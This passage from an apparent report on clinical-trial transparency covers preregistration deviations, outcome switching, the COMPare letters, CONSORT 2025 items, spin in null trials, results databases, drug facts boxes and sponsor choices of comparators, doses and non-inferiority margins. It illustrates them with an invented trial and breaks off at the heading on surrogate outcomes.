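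Vague plans also make it hard to check whether researchers followed them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans before making any comparisons. For four, they could not tell with confidence which document was the final plan, and seven lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. The badge required authors to declare that a plan existed at a permanent address, but nobody reviewed the plan.

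### Silent deviations and outcome switching

Claesen and colleagues compared preregistered plans with published articles for the 27 studies they could check, looking at the hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis. Two studies followed their plan completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 departed from their plan in at least one respect without fully disclosing it, and nine of these disclosed nothing. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), either of which can easily turn a non-significant result into a significant one. These researchers were early adopters of preregistration, and some may not have known what to disclose. But van den Akker and colleagues later examined 300 plans and their papers, published from 2017 to 2020, and also found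 that researchers often failed to follow their plans or to explain their departures.

Many deviations are harmless. In one study, researchers planned to recruit 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake and reported it. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt wherever the plan and paper were compatible, and sent them the assessments for comment, so the deviations they counted are probably not just technicalities. Authors may leave deviations unreported because they expect to be penalized for reporting them. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* found that psychologists worry about the consequences of reporting a deviation. Not reporting a change is safer for authors if reviewers treat admitted changes as faults and never look for hidden ones.

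*Outcome switching*, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one registered without saying so, is the deviation that most directly restores presenter discretion. Of the 69 trials that Cristea and colleagues found were registered in time, 24 (35%) had a primary outcome in the paper that differed from the registry in what it measured, how or when. Some authors may have explained the change, so these may not all be cases of outcome switching. In another eight trials, either the paper named no primary outcome or the registry entry was too imprecise to compare. That leaves 37 of the original 130 trials (28%) with a main outcome that was registered in time and reported without a substantive change.

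Changed outcomes often favour the treatment, though they don't have to. The best evidence for this comes from a systematic review of 27 earlier studies, which *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) summarises. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined the direction of the changes, and found that they favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they could not see every outcome that investigators had measured.

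### The COMPare project

Goldacre and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if someone reported these discrepancies as they appeared. For six weeks in late 2015, their team at Oxford checked every trial published in five leading medical journals. They took the planned outcomes from a protocol written before the trial began, or from the registry entry if there was no such protocol, and searched the paper for each one. If the authors had disclosed a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. When they found an undisclosed discrepancy, they sent the journal a short letter for publication. They sent 58 letters for the 67 trials they checked.

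| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

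The first two percentages are based on only nine and four outcomes, respectively. Authors followed their plans less closely for secondary outcomes than for primary ones. They reported 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes they had specified, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial. These discrepancies are why the *New England Journal of Medicine* received 20 letters despite its good record on primary outcomes.

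Its editors rejected all the letters. They said the journal lacked space to report every secondary outcome, even though authors had added many new ones, and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and protocol. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* also rejected every letter, and its editors said inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days, and left the trial authors to reply. The *British Medical Journal* published the two letters it received online and formally corrected one trial.

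The editors of *Annals* published the letters but rejected the approach. They had reviewed the trials and found nothing that would change the interpretation, and wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, because Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy mattered, so the 87% of trials that needed a letter does not show how many misled readers. Goldacre and colleagues also applied a strict standard, counting the same measurement on a different date as a separate outcome. In one trial, measurements of depression and anxiety at several dates produced 21 unplanned outcomes, and its authors complained that this exaggerated the problem. But the choice of date can more than double an apparent effect, as in the exercise trial described earlier. Registration was also supposed to let readers judge for themselves whether changes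 mattered, rather than rely on an editor's assurance.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from trial authors, who answered 20 of the 23 published letters. Some stressed how hard trials are to run, and one team mentioned that its 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent a decade on the work. Others cited protocols that the public could not see, or said that the missing outcomes would appear in a later paper.

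In the most substantial defence, a blood pressure trial team argued that it had fixed its analysis and listed its outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. If that is right, the team could not have chosen outcomes to suit the results, and statisticians on drug trials routinely finish their plans at this stage. Goldacre and colleagues reply that the paper should still have declared any change made after the trial began. Both positions are reasonable. A late change made under blinding may be innocent, but outsiders can't distinguish it from any other late change unless the researchers report when and why they made it.

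### Can readers judge a test after a deviation?

Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* that even full disclosure may not be enough. He mainly disputes the view of the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who holds that preregistration exists to let other people judge the *severity* of a test. In Lakens's usage, taken from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Outsiders can compare the plan with the report, look for choices that made a false positive more likely, and assess each disclosed deviation on its merits.

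Rubin objects that researchers also describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", and a plan that allows deviations no longer has a known error rate. An error rate describes what would happen if investigators repeated the whole procedure many times with a new sample each time, and each sample might prompt a different deviation. Readers see only the deviation that the actual sample prompted, so they can't tell what the investigators would have done with the others.

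Suppose the investigators replace their planned test with another one and disclose the change. If they would have switched whatever the planned test showed, the chance of a false positive stays at 5%. If they would have switched only when the planned test was not significant, and the two tests are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The published paper could be identical in both cases. Rubin concludes that a preregistered procedure that permits such deviations is no more transparent than an unregistered one.

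He also argues that preregistration is irrelevant to severity as Karl Popper defined it, although Lakens and colleagues cite Popper in its favour. Popper's measure is p(e, hb) / p(e, b), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. The formula does not depend on when or why the researcher thought of the hypothesis. Popper expected scientists to be biased and relied on their colleagues to criticise them. But colleagues can criticise only the evidence they are shown. If a sponsor publishes the 55% headline and withholds the other two rows of the table, colleagues will assess severity using the wrong *e*.

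Rubin's argument about error rates is sound for deviations that depend on the sample. It has less force when the reason for a change clearly had nothing to do with the results, such as a clinic closing. Even where the argument holds, readers can still learn something from a plan. In the invented trial, suppose the investigators had registered an analysis of everyone randomised and then switched to completers. Readers with the plan could ask for the original analysis and compare its p-value of 0.17 with the reported 0.03. They still wouldn't know the procedure's exact error rate, but they would know that the claim depends entirely on the switch. Without a plan, the investigators could still report both analyses, but readers couldn't tell whether they had left any out. Lakens seems to be right that disclosed deviations can be assessed, if that means making a reasoned judgement about a particular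 change and not calculating a corrected error rate.

Someone other than the presenter has to make that judgement, because the presenter's silence is the problem in most of the cases above. Ordinary readers are poorly placed to do it. At one to seven hours each, checking the 67 trials that five journals published in six weeks would take 67 to 469 hours, and every reader who wanted to be sure would have to repeat the work. An editor or reviewer could do it once, before publication, while the authors still need the journal's approval and can be made to report the planned analysis. Second-stage reviewers of Registered Reports already have this job. Elsewhere, editors have tended to leave it to authors, registries or readers, and when the Oxford team did the checking after publication, journals never published 35 of its 58 letters.

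## What do CONSORT and mandatory results tables fix?

An editor can hold authors to a registered plan only if the paper contains the numbers they planned to report. CONSORT calls for those numbers, and mandatory results tables put similar numbers on a public website even if nobody publishes a paper.

Six academics settled the wording of the current version after consulting the survey panel and the experts described earlier. *CONSORT 2025 statement* reports that 198 of the 317 people surveyed were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 73 were trial investigators and 17 represented patients, with some in more than one category. Votes at the expert meeting were advisory. The template's writers are therefore mostly people who design, run or analyse trials and will have to follow the list themselves, but no sponsor could shape it to suit a particular trial.

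### The items that limit discretion

Of the 30 items, 14 concern a trial's methods and seven its results. The others cover the title and abstract, registration and data sharing, the introduction and the discussion. Authors can address an item anywhere in the article. On the blank form, *CONSORT 2025 checklist*, they enter the page where they have done so, which tells an editor where to look. Many items have little to do with presenter discretion, but these do:

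| Item | What authors report | What a reader can then see |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | The registry, the date of registration, and where to find the protocol and analysis plan | Whether a plan existed before the results |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons, including unplanned outcomes and analyses | A new main outcome |
| 14 | Each planned outcome, with its measurement, metric, method of aggregation and time point | Whether the result fits the definition |
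| 21 | Who is in each analysis, in which group, and how the authors handled missing data | The denominator |
| 22 | Numbers in each group at every stage, with reasons for losses | Unequal dropout |
| 26 | For every primary and secondary outcome: the number analysed, the number with data, the result in each group, and the effect with its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, both the absolute and the relative effect | A small effect behind a large percentage |
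| 27 | All harms in each group | Harms missing from the abstract |
| 28 | Other analyses, with planned ones kept apart from later ones | A lucky subgroup |

Several of these requirements are stricter than before. *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials conducted using cohorts* reprints the 2010 wording, which only "recommended" giving both absolute and relative effects and asked for "all important harms". The 2025 version makes both effects part of item 26 and drops the word "important", so authors no longer decide which harms are important enough to report. The requirement to report the number of people with data is also new, and it matters because that number usually varies from one date to the next. In the trial of exercise after surgery described earlier, the usual-care group supplied pain scores from 150 patients at six weeks, 133 at six months and 139 at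 twelve months.

A presenter can make a harm look rare by choosing the denominator. Hopewell and colleagues reprint an example of good reporting from a trial of malaria drugs in pregnancy. In 0.3% of the courses of one drug combination, women vomited within 30 minutes of taking the drugs. Among the 410 women whom staff visited at home, 3.2% had vomited in the first three days. The first figure shows how often women failed to keep the dose down and the second shows how often they had a side effect, but an author free to print only the first could have made vomiting look ten times rarer.

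CONSORT also covers the decision about when to end a trial. Investigators who keep checking the data and stop when the results look good tend to overestimate the treatment's effect, because they are likely to stop at a chance high. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. These trials had recorded a median of only 66 events, and the median estimate was that the treatment roughly halved the risk. The trials with the fewest events had the largest estimated effects. In 48 of the trials, the authors did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision. CONSORT items 16 and 23 require authors to explain any planned checks and why the trial stopped.

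### The invented trial under CONSORT

The flow diagram accounts for everyone in a trial. The blank version, *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), starts with the people whom investigators assessed for eligibility and splits into two columns at randomisation. Each column has boxes for those who received their assigned treatment, those who stopped it, those lost to follow-up and those in the analysis. From randomisation onwards, the invented trial would fill them in like this:

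| Box | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost to follow-up for the primary outcome | 100 | 50 |
| Stopped the treatment | At least 200 | – |
| In the analysis, if it covers everyone randomised | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In the analysis, if it covers everyone with data | 900 (100 excluded) | 950 (50 excluded) |
| In the analysis, if it compares completers with controls | 700 (300 excluded) | 950 (50 excluded) |

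A real diagram would have only one of the last three rows. "At least" is there because some of the 100 patients without data may also have stopped the treatment.

The entries for item 26 also depend on which participants the investigators analyse. In the next table, the first number in each pair is for the treated group.

| Item 26 | Everyone randomised | Everyone with data | Completers against controls with data |
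|---|---|---|---|
| Number analysed | 1,000 and 1,000 | 900 and 950 | 700 and 950 |
| Number with data at 12 months | 900 and 950 | 900 and 950 | 900 and 950 |
| Patients admitted | 18 (1.8%) and 27 (2.7%) | 18 (2.0%) and 27 (2.8%) | 9 (1.3%) and 27 (2.8%) |
| Absolute effect (95% confidence interval) | 0.9 points fewer (2.2 fewer to 0.4 more) | 0.8 points fewer (2.2 fewer to 0.6 more) | 1.6 points fewer (2.9 fewer to 0.2 fewer) |
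| Relative effect (95% confidence interval) | 33% fewer (63% fewer to 20% more) | 30% fewer (61% fewer to 27% more) | 55% fewer (79% fewer to 4% fewer) |

Readers who see "cuts admissions by a third" or "cuts admissions by 30%" now also see an absolute reduction of less than one percentage point and a confidence interval that includes an increase in admissions. They can also see that the "a third" figure relies on an assumption about 150 people without data, and that the treated group lost twice as many patients as the control group.

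The top two rows reveal a problem with the claim "cuts admissions by more than half" that the confidence interval does not. The investigators had outcome data on 900 treated patients but analysed only 700. The flow diagram shows that they left out the other 200 because these patients had stopped the treatment. Before 2025, readers often had no way to learn whether patients had stopped. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 192 drug trials in leading journals, only a third of which reported how well patients kept to their medication. Trial reports should now include this information under a new item, number 24.

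The right-hand column still leaves out the 9 admissions among the missing 200. Item 26 requires the investigators to print the other two columns only if they planned those analyses. Without those columns, a reader has reason to distrust the headline but lacks the information to correct it.

### Why the checklist needs a registered plan

CONSORT limits how authors report an outcome but leaves the choice of outcome to them. Investigators who measured four outcomes and registered none could call the most favourable one primary, leave out the other three and still complete every item. Under item 14, authors must report the "prespecified" outcomes, but a reader can check that they were prespecified only against a dated record. Readers also need that record to check item 10, because authors who silently change their main outcome, as many do, will also leave the change out of the checklist.

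Items 2 and 3 are therefore more important than they look, because an editor who has the registration date and the analysis plan can tell whether the word "prespecified" is accurate and ask for any planned result that is missing.

Hopewell and colleagues illustrate honest labelling of unplanned analyses with a passage from a trial whose investigators had planned no subgroup analyses. The investigators later compared forceps and vacuum extraction births, called the comparison post hoc, and used a 99% confidence interval instead of the usual 95% to make it less likely that a chance difference would look real.

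### How closely do authors follow CONSORT?

Journals have mostly encouraged authors to use CONSORT without making sure that they do. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) report in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* that more than 600 journals had endorsed it by 2012. But a journal could count as an endorser just by recommending the checklist in its instructions to authors, and too little was known about enforcement for the researchers to study it.

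Turner and colleagues summarise a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't. They used 27 measures of complete reporting: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, and five of the differences were significant at a strict 1% threshold. For example, trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain how investigators hid upcoming group assignments from the staff who enrolled patients, and 61% more likely to explain the sample size.

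Apart from the total score, the significant differences were in reporting of the introduction and the trial design. Reporting of participant flow did not differ significantly, although 16 evaluations had examined it in 2,140 trials. The evidence is therefore weakest for some of the items that matter most here. The comparison also cannot establish that endorsement caused the improvement, because none of the evaluations assigned journals at random, and journals that endorse a guideline may have stricter editors anyway. Three of the five researchers declare that they led the development of CONSORT.

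Reviews published since 2024 still find large gaps:

- *A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* covers 131 trials of osteopathic treatment. On average they met 57% of the checklist, with a range from 18% to 97%.
- *Facelift Randomized Controlled Trials Compliance With CONSORT Checklist* gives a mean of 56%.
- *The reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in Chinese herbal medicine*, which covers trials in diabetes, gives a mean of 54%. Only four trials met more than 80% of the checklist, though reporting tended to improve over time.

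These are specialised fields, and trials in the leading general journals may do better. The averages also give every item the same weight. Among the osteopathic trials, 99% had an adequate introduction, but only 4% told readers where to find the protocol. Among the facelift trials, 20% reported a registration and 30% a protocol. Authors thus tend to omit the items that readers need to compare a paper with the trial's plan.

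They often omit the denominators too. *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* found a flow diagram in 76.6% of articles, but only 55.0% gave all the numbers from screening to results and the reasons eligible babies were left out. In *Completeness of Reporting and Intervention Description in Articles on Psychological Interventions*, only three of eight trials in young people with scoliosis reported how many participants were in each analysis. Nearly all of this evidence is from trials before the 2025 update, so it is too early to know whether the stricter items will help.

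### Null results in favourable words

A paper can include every CONSORT item and still mislead a hurried reader, because authors write the abstract in their own words. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) looked for "spin", meaning any way of stressing a treatment's benefits or distracting readers from the main result when that result was not significant. From 616 reports of trials published in December 2006, they selected the 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome and no significant difference on it.

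They found a favourable gloss in the title of 18% of the reports, in the abstract's conclusions in 58%, and in the main text's conclusions in 50%. In 24%, the abstract's conclusions dealt only with how well the treatment worked. These figures depend on the readers' judgement, and a non-significant result does not prove that a treatment is useless. But in all 72 papers, the readers could identify the main outcome and see that its result was null, so the problem wasn't that the result had been left out.

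Later counts are no better. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found spin in 31 of 59 null trials published in the field's five leading journals in 2019 and 2020. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 abstracts. The most common form in the results sections of the dental abstracts was comparing patients with their own condition at the start of the trial. Patients often improve over time whatever treatment they get, so an improvement within the treated group does not show that the treatment caused it. Other authors singled out one time point with a significant result, or a significant secondary outcome.

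In the invented trial, the abstract could conclude that "admissions were markedly lower in patients who completed the treatment" even if the paper included a correct table for everyone randomised. Under item 29, the interpretation should be consistent with the results, but an editor has to judge whether it is, and many readers read only the abstract.

Registration may restrain the most blatant cases. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 78 null trials of acupuncture. The abstract's conclusions had a gloss in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for conclusions that focused only on effectiveness, which appeared in 7 of the 27 registered trials and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones. This is only weak evidence, because the sample is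 small, this is one of several types of gloss, and careful researchers may be more likely to register.

### The ClinicalTrials.gov results database

A results table gives sponsors much less room for favourable wording. The 2007 US law requires them to post results within a year of a trial's completion, whether or not a journal has published them. *Linking ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed to Track Results of Interventional Human Clinical Trials* describes four parts to each entry: the flow of participants, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes, and adverse events. Each part has required and optional fields, and sponsors enter totals for each group, not data on individual patients. *Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that the tables have a column for each group and rows for the data, so a sponsor who enters results only for the treated group leaves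 the control group's column empty.

*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* describes the three fields in which sponsors define their own outcomes. The outcome title names the measurement and how to summarise it, the description adds details such as cutoffs, and the time frame gives the dates. For the invented trial, a sponsor could enter "percentage of participants with at least one overnight hospital admission" as the title and "12 months after randomisation" as the time frame.

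In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) tested whether trial results are reported more fully in the database than in journals. They randomly sampled 600 drug trials that had results in the database in March 2012, of which 594 were eligible. They found no journal article for 297 of the 594, so the database may have been the only public source of results for half of these trials. They then compared the database entry with the article for 202 trials that had both.

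| Percentage of trials that reported | Database | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Number analysed in each group | 96% | 88% |
| Number lost to follow-up in each group | 66% | 53% |
| Reasons for excluding people from the analysis | 8% | 7% |
| Number of events, for yes-or-no outcomes (73 trials) | 55% | 66% |
| All serious adverse events, by group | 99% | 63% |
| Number of people assessed for eligibility | 1% | 65% |

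The table format clearly improved the reporting of serious harms, which authors could leave out of an article but sponsors almost never left out of the database. It improved the reporting of benefits less. Almost half of the entries with a yes-or-no outcome lacked the number of events, and hardly any sponsor gave reasons for leaving people out of the analysis. In the invented trial, a reader of such an entry might learn that the sponsor had analysed 700 treated patients, but not why it had left others out. The 2016 regulation should make more recent entries better on this point.

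Riveros and colleagues had both the database entry and the journal article for each of the 202 trials, but they could not compare the main result in 96 of them, often because one source lacked the necessary figures. Numbers of events matched in 27 of the 31 trials where they could compare them. In other trials, the sponsor had reported one metric in the database and another in the journal. For one trial, the database gave the average at the end, 1.12 in the treated group and 1.14 in the control group, while the article gave the change since the start, 0.59 and 0.54. Both pairs can be true, but the gap between the groups is 0.02 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the sponsor could still choose what to show journal readers.

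Many results also appeared late. The median time from completion to public posting was 19 months, and at least three-quarters of the trials took 14 months or more, although the law allows 12. Not all of these delays were breaches, because a quarter of the trials had no site in the United States and the times include checks by the National Institutes of Health. But the sample includes only trials with posted results, so it leaves out the worst offenders. It also predates the 2016 regulation, so it can't show current compliance. Late or missing entries matter because a sponsor who posts nothing keeps all the discretion that the table would have removed.

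### The drug facts box

The registry's tables are written for people who know how to read trial results. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a simpler, one-page table for patients, the *drug facts box*, which gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers beside those of a comparator. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes the box for Lunesta, a sleeping pill. People who took it fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for those on a sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The drug's two main trials together showed no meaningful advantage over placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and the box gives that result beside the rates of brain swelling and bleeding.

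Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of the drug facts box in 2009. In one of them, according to the registry record reproduced in MedPath's *The Drug Facts Box*, the researchers recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers and assigned them to one of two groups. Both groups received advertisements for two drugs. One group's advertisements had the usual "brief summary", the small print that accompanies American drug advertising, and the other group's had a drug facts box instead. Participants were 35 to 70 years old and answered questions by post, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The trial with 231 people compared two types of heartburn drug, which HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* identifies as a histamine-2 blocker and a proton-pump inhibitor. The other, with 219 people, compared a statin with a blood thinner.

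Dartmouth Medicine reports that in the heartburn trial, 70% of people given the box recognised that one drug was a lot more effective than the other, compared with 8% of those given the usual summary. In the other trial, 72% of the box group and 9% of the usual-summary group correctly identified how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. In the usual-summary group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

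The trials do not isolate the effect of the table format. In a passage quoted by HCPLive, the researchers explained the result by saying that most people chose wrongly without the data and rightly with it. They also complained that neither official guidance nor legislation called for routine figures on effectiveness. The box therefore both supplied numbers that the control group lacked and arranged them clearly. A paragraph with the same numbers might have done nearly as well. Participants also answered questions with the page in front of them, which is easier than remembering the figures at a pharmacy. The researchers filled in the boxes themselves, and a drug company that chose the rows might have produced something less helpful.

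Later research extended the idea to side effects. Readers need a placebo column to see how many patients who had symptoms while taking a drug would have had them anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomised comparison of standard leaflets with three alternatives, including versions of the drug facts box.

### Free text, checklist and table

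A press release, a paper that follows CONSORT and an entry in the results database leave the presenter with different choices:

| Choice | Free text | CONSORT checklist | Results database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any that the investigators measured | Authors name the planned outcomes and report all of them | The sponsor defines the outcomes, and each gets a table |
| Comparator | Any | Authors describe it and give results for every group | Every group has a column |
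| Denominator | Any, without explanation | Any, but authors disclose it beside the number with data | Any, but the sponsor discloses it and explains exclusions |
| Effect | Absolute or relative | Both, for yes-or-no outcomes | Results for each group, which readers can compare themselves |
| Harms | Whichever the presenter mentions | All, by group | All serious ones, and usually only the commoner of the others |
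| Wording | Free | Free, though it should fit the results | Little room in the table |

The sponsor of the invented trial could choose completers as the main analysis in a press release, a paper or the database. The press release could say "cuts admissions by more than half" without giving any numbers. In the paper, the authors would have to show that they had analysed 700 of the 900 patients with data. In the database, the sponsor would have to enter 700 and explain the other 300 patients in the trial, and would have no field for the headline.

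The database is the most restrictive of the three, but it is also the one most readers are least likely to see. A patient who sees an advertisement is unlikely to look up the trial on a government website, and the sponsor can still write the advertisement as it likes within advertising rules. In the two trials of the drug facts box, by contrast, the numbers appeared on the same page as the sales claim.

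## How can a fixed template mislead?

The researchers who tested the drug facts box chose its rows, and none of them made the drugs. In most drug trials, however, the sponsor writes the template and can choose a comparator, dose, outcome and threshold for success that favour its product. It has good reason to do so, because a favourable trial is worth thousands of pages of advertising, according to Smith (2005) in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*. Official forms can also mislead, even though the companies that fill them in did not write them.

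### Comparators and doses

A sponsor can easily make a drug look good by testing it against a placebo, an inferior rival, or a good rival at the wrong dose. Too low a dose makes the rival less effective, and too high a dose gives patients more side effects. These choices aren't deviations if they are in the preregistered plan.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, took the abstracts of 30 drug company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They masked the drug names and doses and asked two physicians which drug came out ahead. The physicians picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid. Those conclusions can't both be true of the drugs in general, though each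 may be accurate for the doses and patients in its own trials.

Several studies in the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, and found more side effects but no more benefit above that. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Its competitors consistently used higher doses in theirs. Some allowed up to 12 mg, and one excluded the 4 mg dose that experts had come to recommend. Several trials underdosed olanzapine, capping it at 15 mg when the most effective dose was 20 mg. Many investigators took their doses from the manufacturer's package insert, so a sponsor could defend a poor choice of dose by citing its rival's own insert.

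The choice of patients can matter as much as the dose. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several of the newer drugs were tested against it, so some of the patients had probably already tried it. Few reports stated that investigators had excluded people who had not responded to it. A trial that includes such people gives risperidone to patients it has already failed to help.

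Heres and colleagues call most of these problems subtle and stress that they can't prove any of them changed a result. They also list reporting faults, such as leaving out likely side effects, which a mandatory results table would catch. But a results table would not reveal a bad dose. CONSORT requires authors to report the funder's role in the design, which Hopewell and colleagues say helps readers judge whether the comparator was relevant. A reader who learns that the sponsor chose the dose still has to know enough pharmacology to see that the dose was wrong.

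### How much of the sponsor's advantage comes from design?

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. It found no difference in how the studies randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report, and sponsored studies did better on blinding. The standard checks of study quality therefore could not account for the advantage. Part of it came from the wording of the conclusions, which agreed with the studies' own results less often in sponsored studies.

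One weakness of the comparison is that companies may simply test better drugs. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reduce this problem in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which address much the same question. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of their data, commercially funded trials made treatments look modestly better (ratio of odds ratios 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.96).

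Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compares trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. For example, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Differences in dose, trial length, trial size and the kinds of patients explained only about 4% of the effect. Unpublished trials seemed to explain much more, perhaps half or even 90%, depending on how many there were. The effect was also smaller among preregistered trials, as one would expect if the main problem was that companies didn't publish unfavorable results.

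This is the best evidence against trial design as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out some effect of design. The confidence interval for the 4% runs from −38% to 45%, and Oostrom could adjust only for features that the trials had recorded. There were too few antipsychotic trials to give a clear answer about the drugs that Heres and colleagues studied. More importantly, comparing the same pairs of drugs leaves out the sponsor's choice of which rival to test against. In a separate analysis, Oostrom found that sponsors chose worse rivals. Preregistration makes it harder for sponsors to hide unfavorable results, but they can still choose which drugs to compare.

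### Non-inferiority margins

A *non-inferiority trial* is meant to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The investigators fix a *margin*, the largest shortfall they will accept, and claim success if the whole confidence interval stays within it. This design is sensible for a drug that is safer or cheaper than the standard, but it lets whoever sets the margin decide what counts as "not much worse".

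In two of the trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, the threshold was just over 60% of patients' improvement on the comparator. Suppose patients on the standard drug improve by 20 points on a symptom scale. A new drug could then count as non-inferior even if the confidence interval for its improvement reached down to about 12 points. But patients on placebo often improve too. If they improve by 10 points, the standard drug adds 10 points of its own and the new one might add only 2. The company could register this threshold, report it in full and truthfully announce that the new drug was non-inferior.

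*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 trials from 2011 that compared active treatments and had at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of them, and about 83% of those had a favourable result for the experimental treatment, compared with 59% of the trials funded only by nonprofit institutions. Of the 57 industry-funded trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design, 55 had a favourable result.

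Late or missing registration can't explain the gap, because 86% of the industry-funded trials were on a registry, compared with 74% of the nonprofit ones. Flacco and colleagues suggest instead that companies may run better trials, test drugs that are likely to succeed, choose favourable designs, or leave failures unpublished. They could not determine how much each contributed.

In a reply titled *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) reanalysed 175 earlier non-inferiority comparisons. The experimental treatment succeeded in 145 of them (83%), with no important difference between funders. They call the design "safe" for sponsors, and it seems to be about as safe for other funders. Many new drugs are about as good as the old ones, so a high success rate doesn't prove misdirection. But it does mean that a reader learns little from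 the word "non-inferior" without knowing the margin and why the investigators chose it.

### Agreement before the trial

Design faults are easiest to fix before a trial recruits patients. Heres and colleagues suggest that a sponsor ask the rival manufacturer to propose the dose of its own drug and how quickly to raise it. Regulators or independent experts could also check the protocol. Rivals are well placed to spot an unfair comparison, but sponsors rarely invite them. Flacco and colleagues examined 319 trials and found only three in which two companies jointly funded a comparison between their competing drugs.

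A company can ask the US Food and Drug Administration for a *special protocol assessment*, in which the agency reviews the design of a planned trial. If the agency agrees that the trial could support approval, it generally has to stand by that agreement, but it can withdraw if a substantial scientific issue emerges after the trial begins. In 2013 it withdrew from its agreement with Amarin, which had tested a fish-oil drug in people with raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial had achieved the agreed reduction in triglycerides, but by then trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. The agency no longer accepted the reduction as sufficient evidence of a benefit.

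That dispute shows how an agreed design can look worse as knowledge improves. Regulators also agree to designs based on what they need to know. An agency deciding whether a drug works may accept a comparison with placebo, while a doctor choosing between two drugs would learn more from a fair comparison of both.

### Surrogate outcomes

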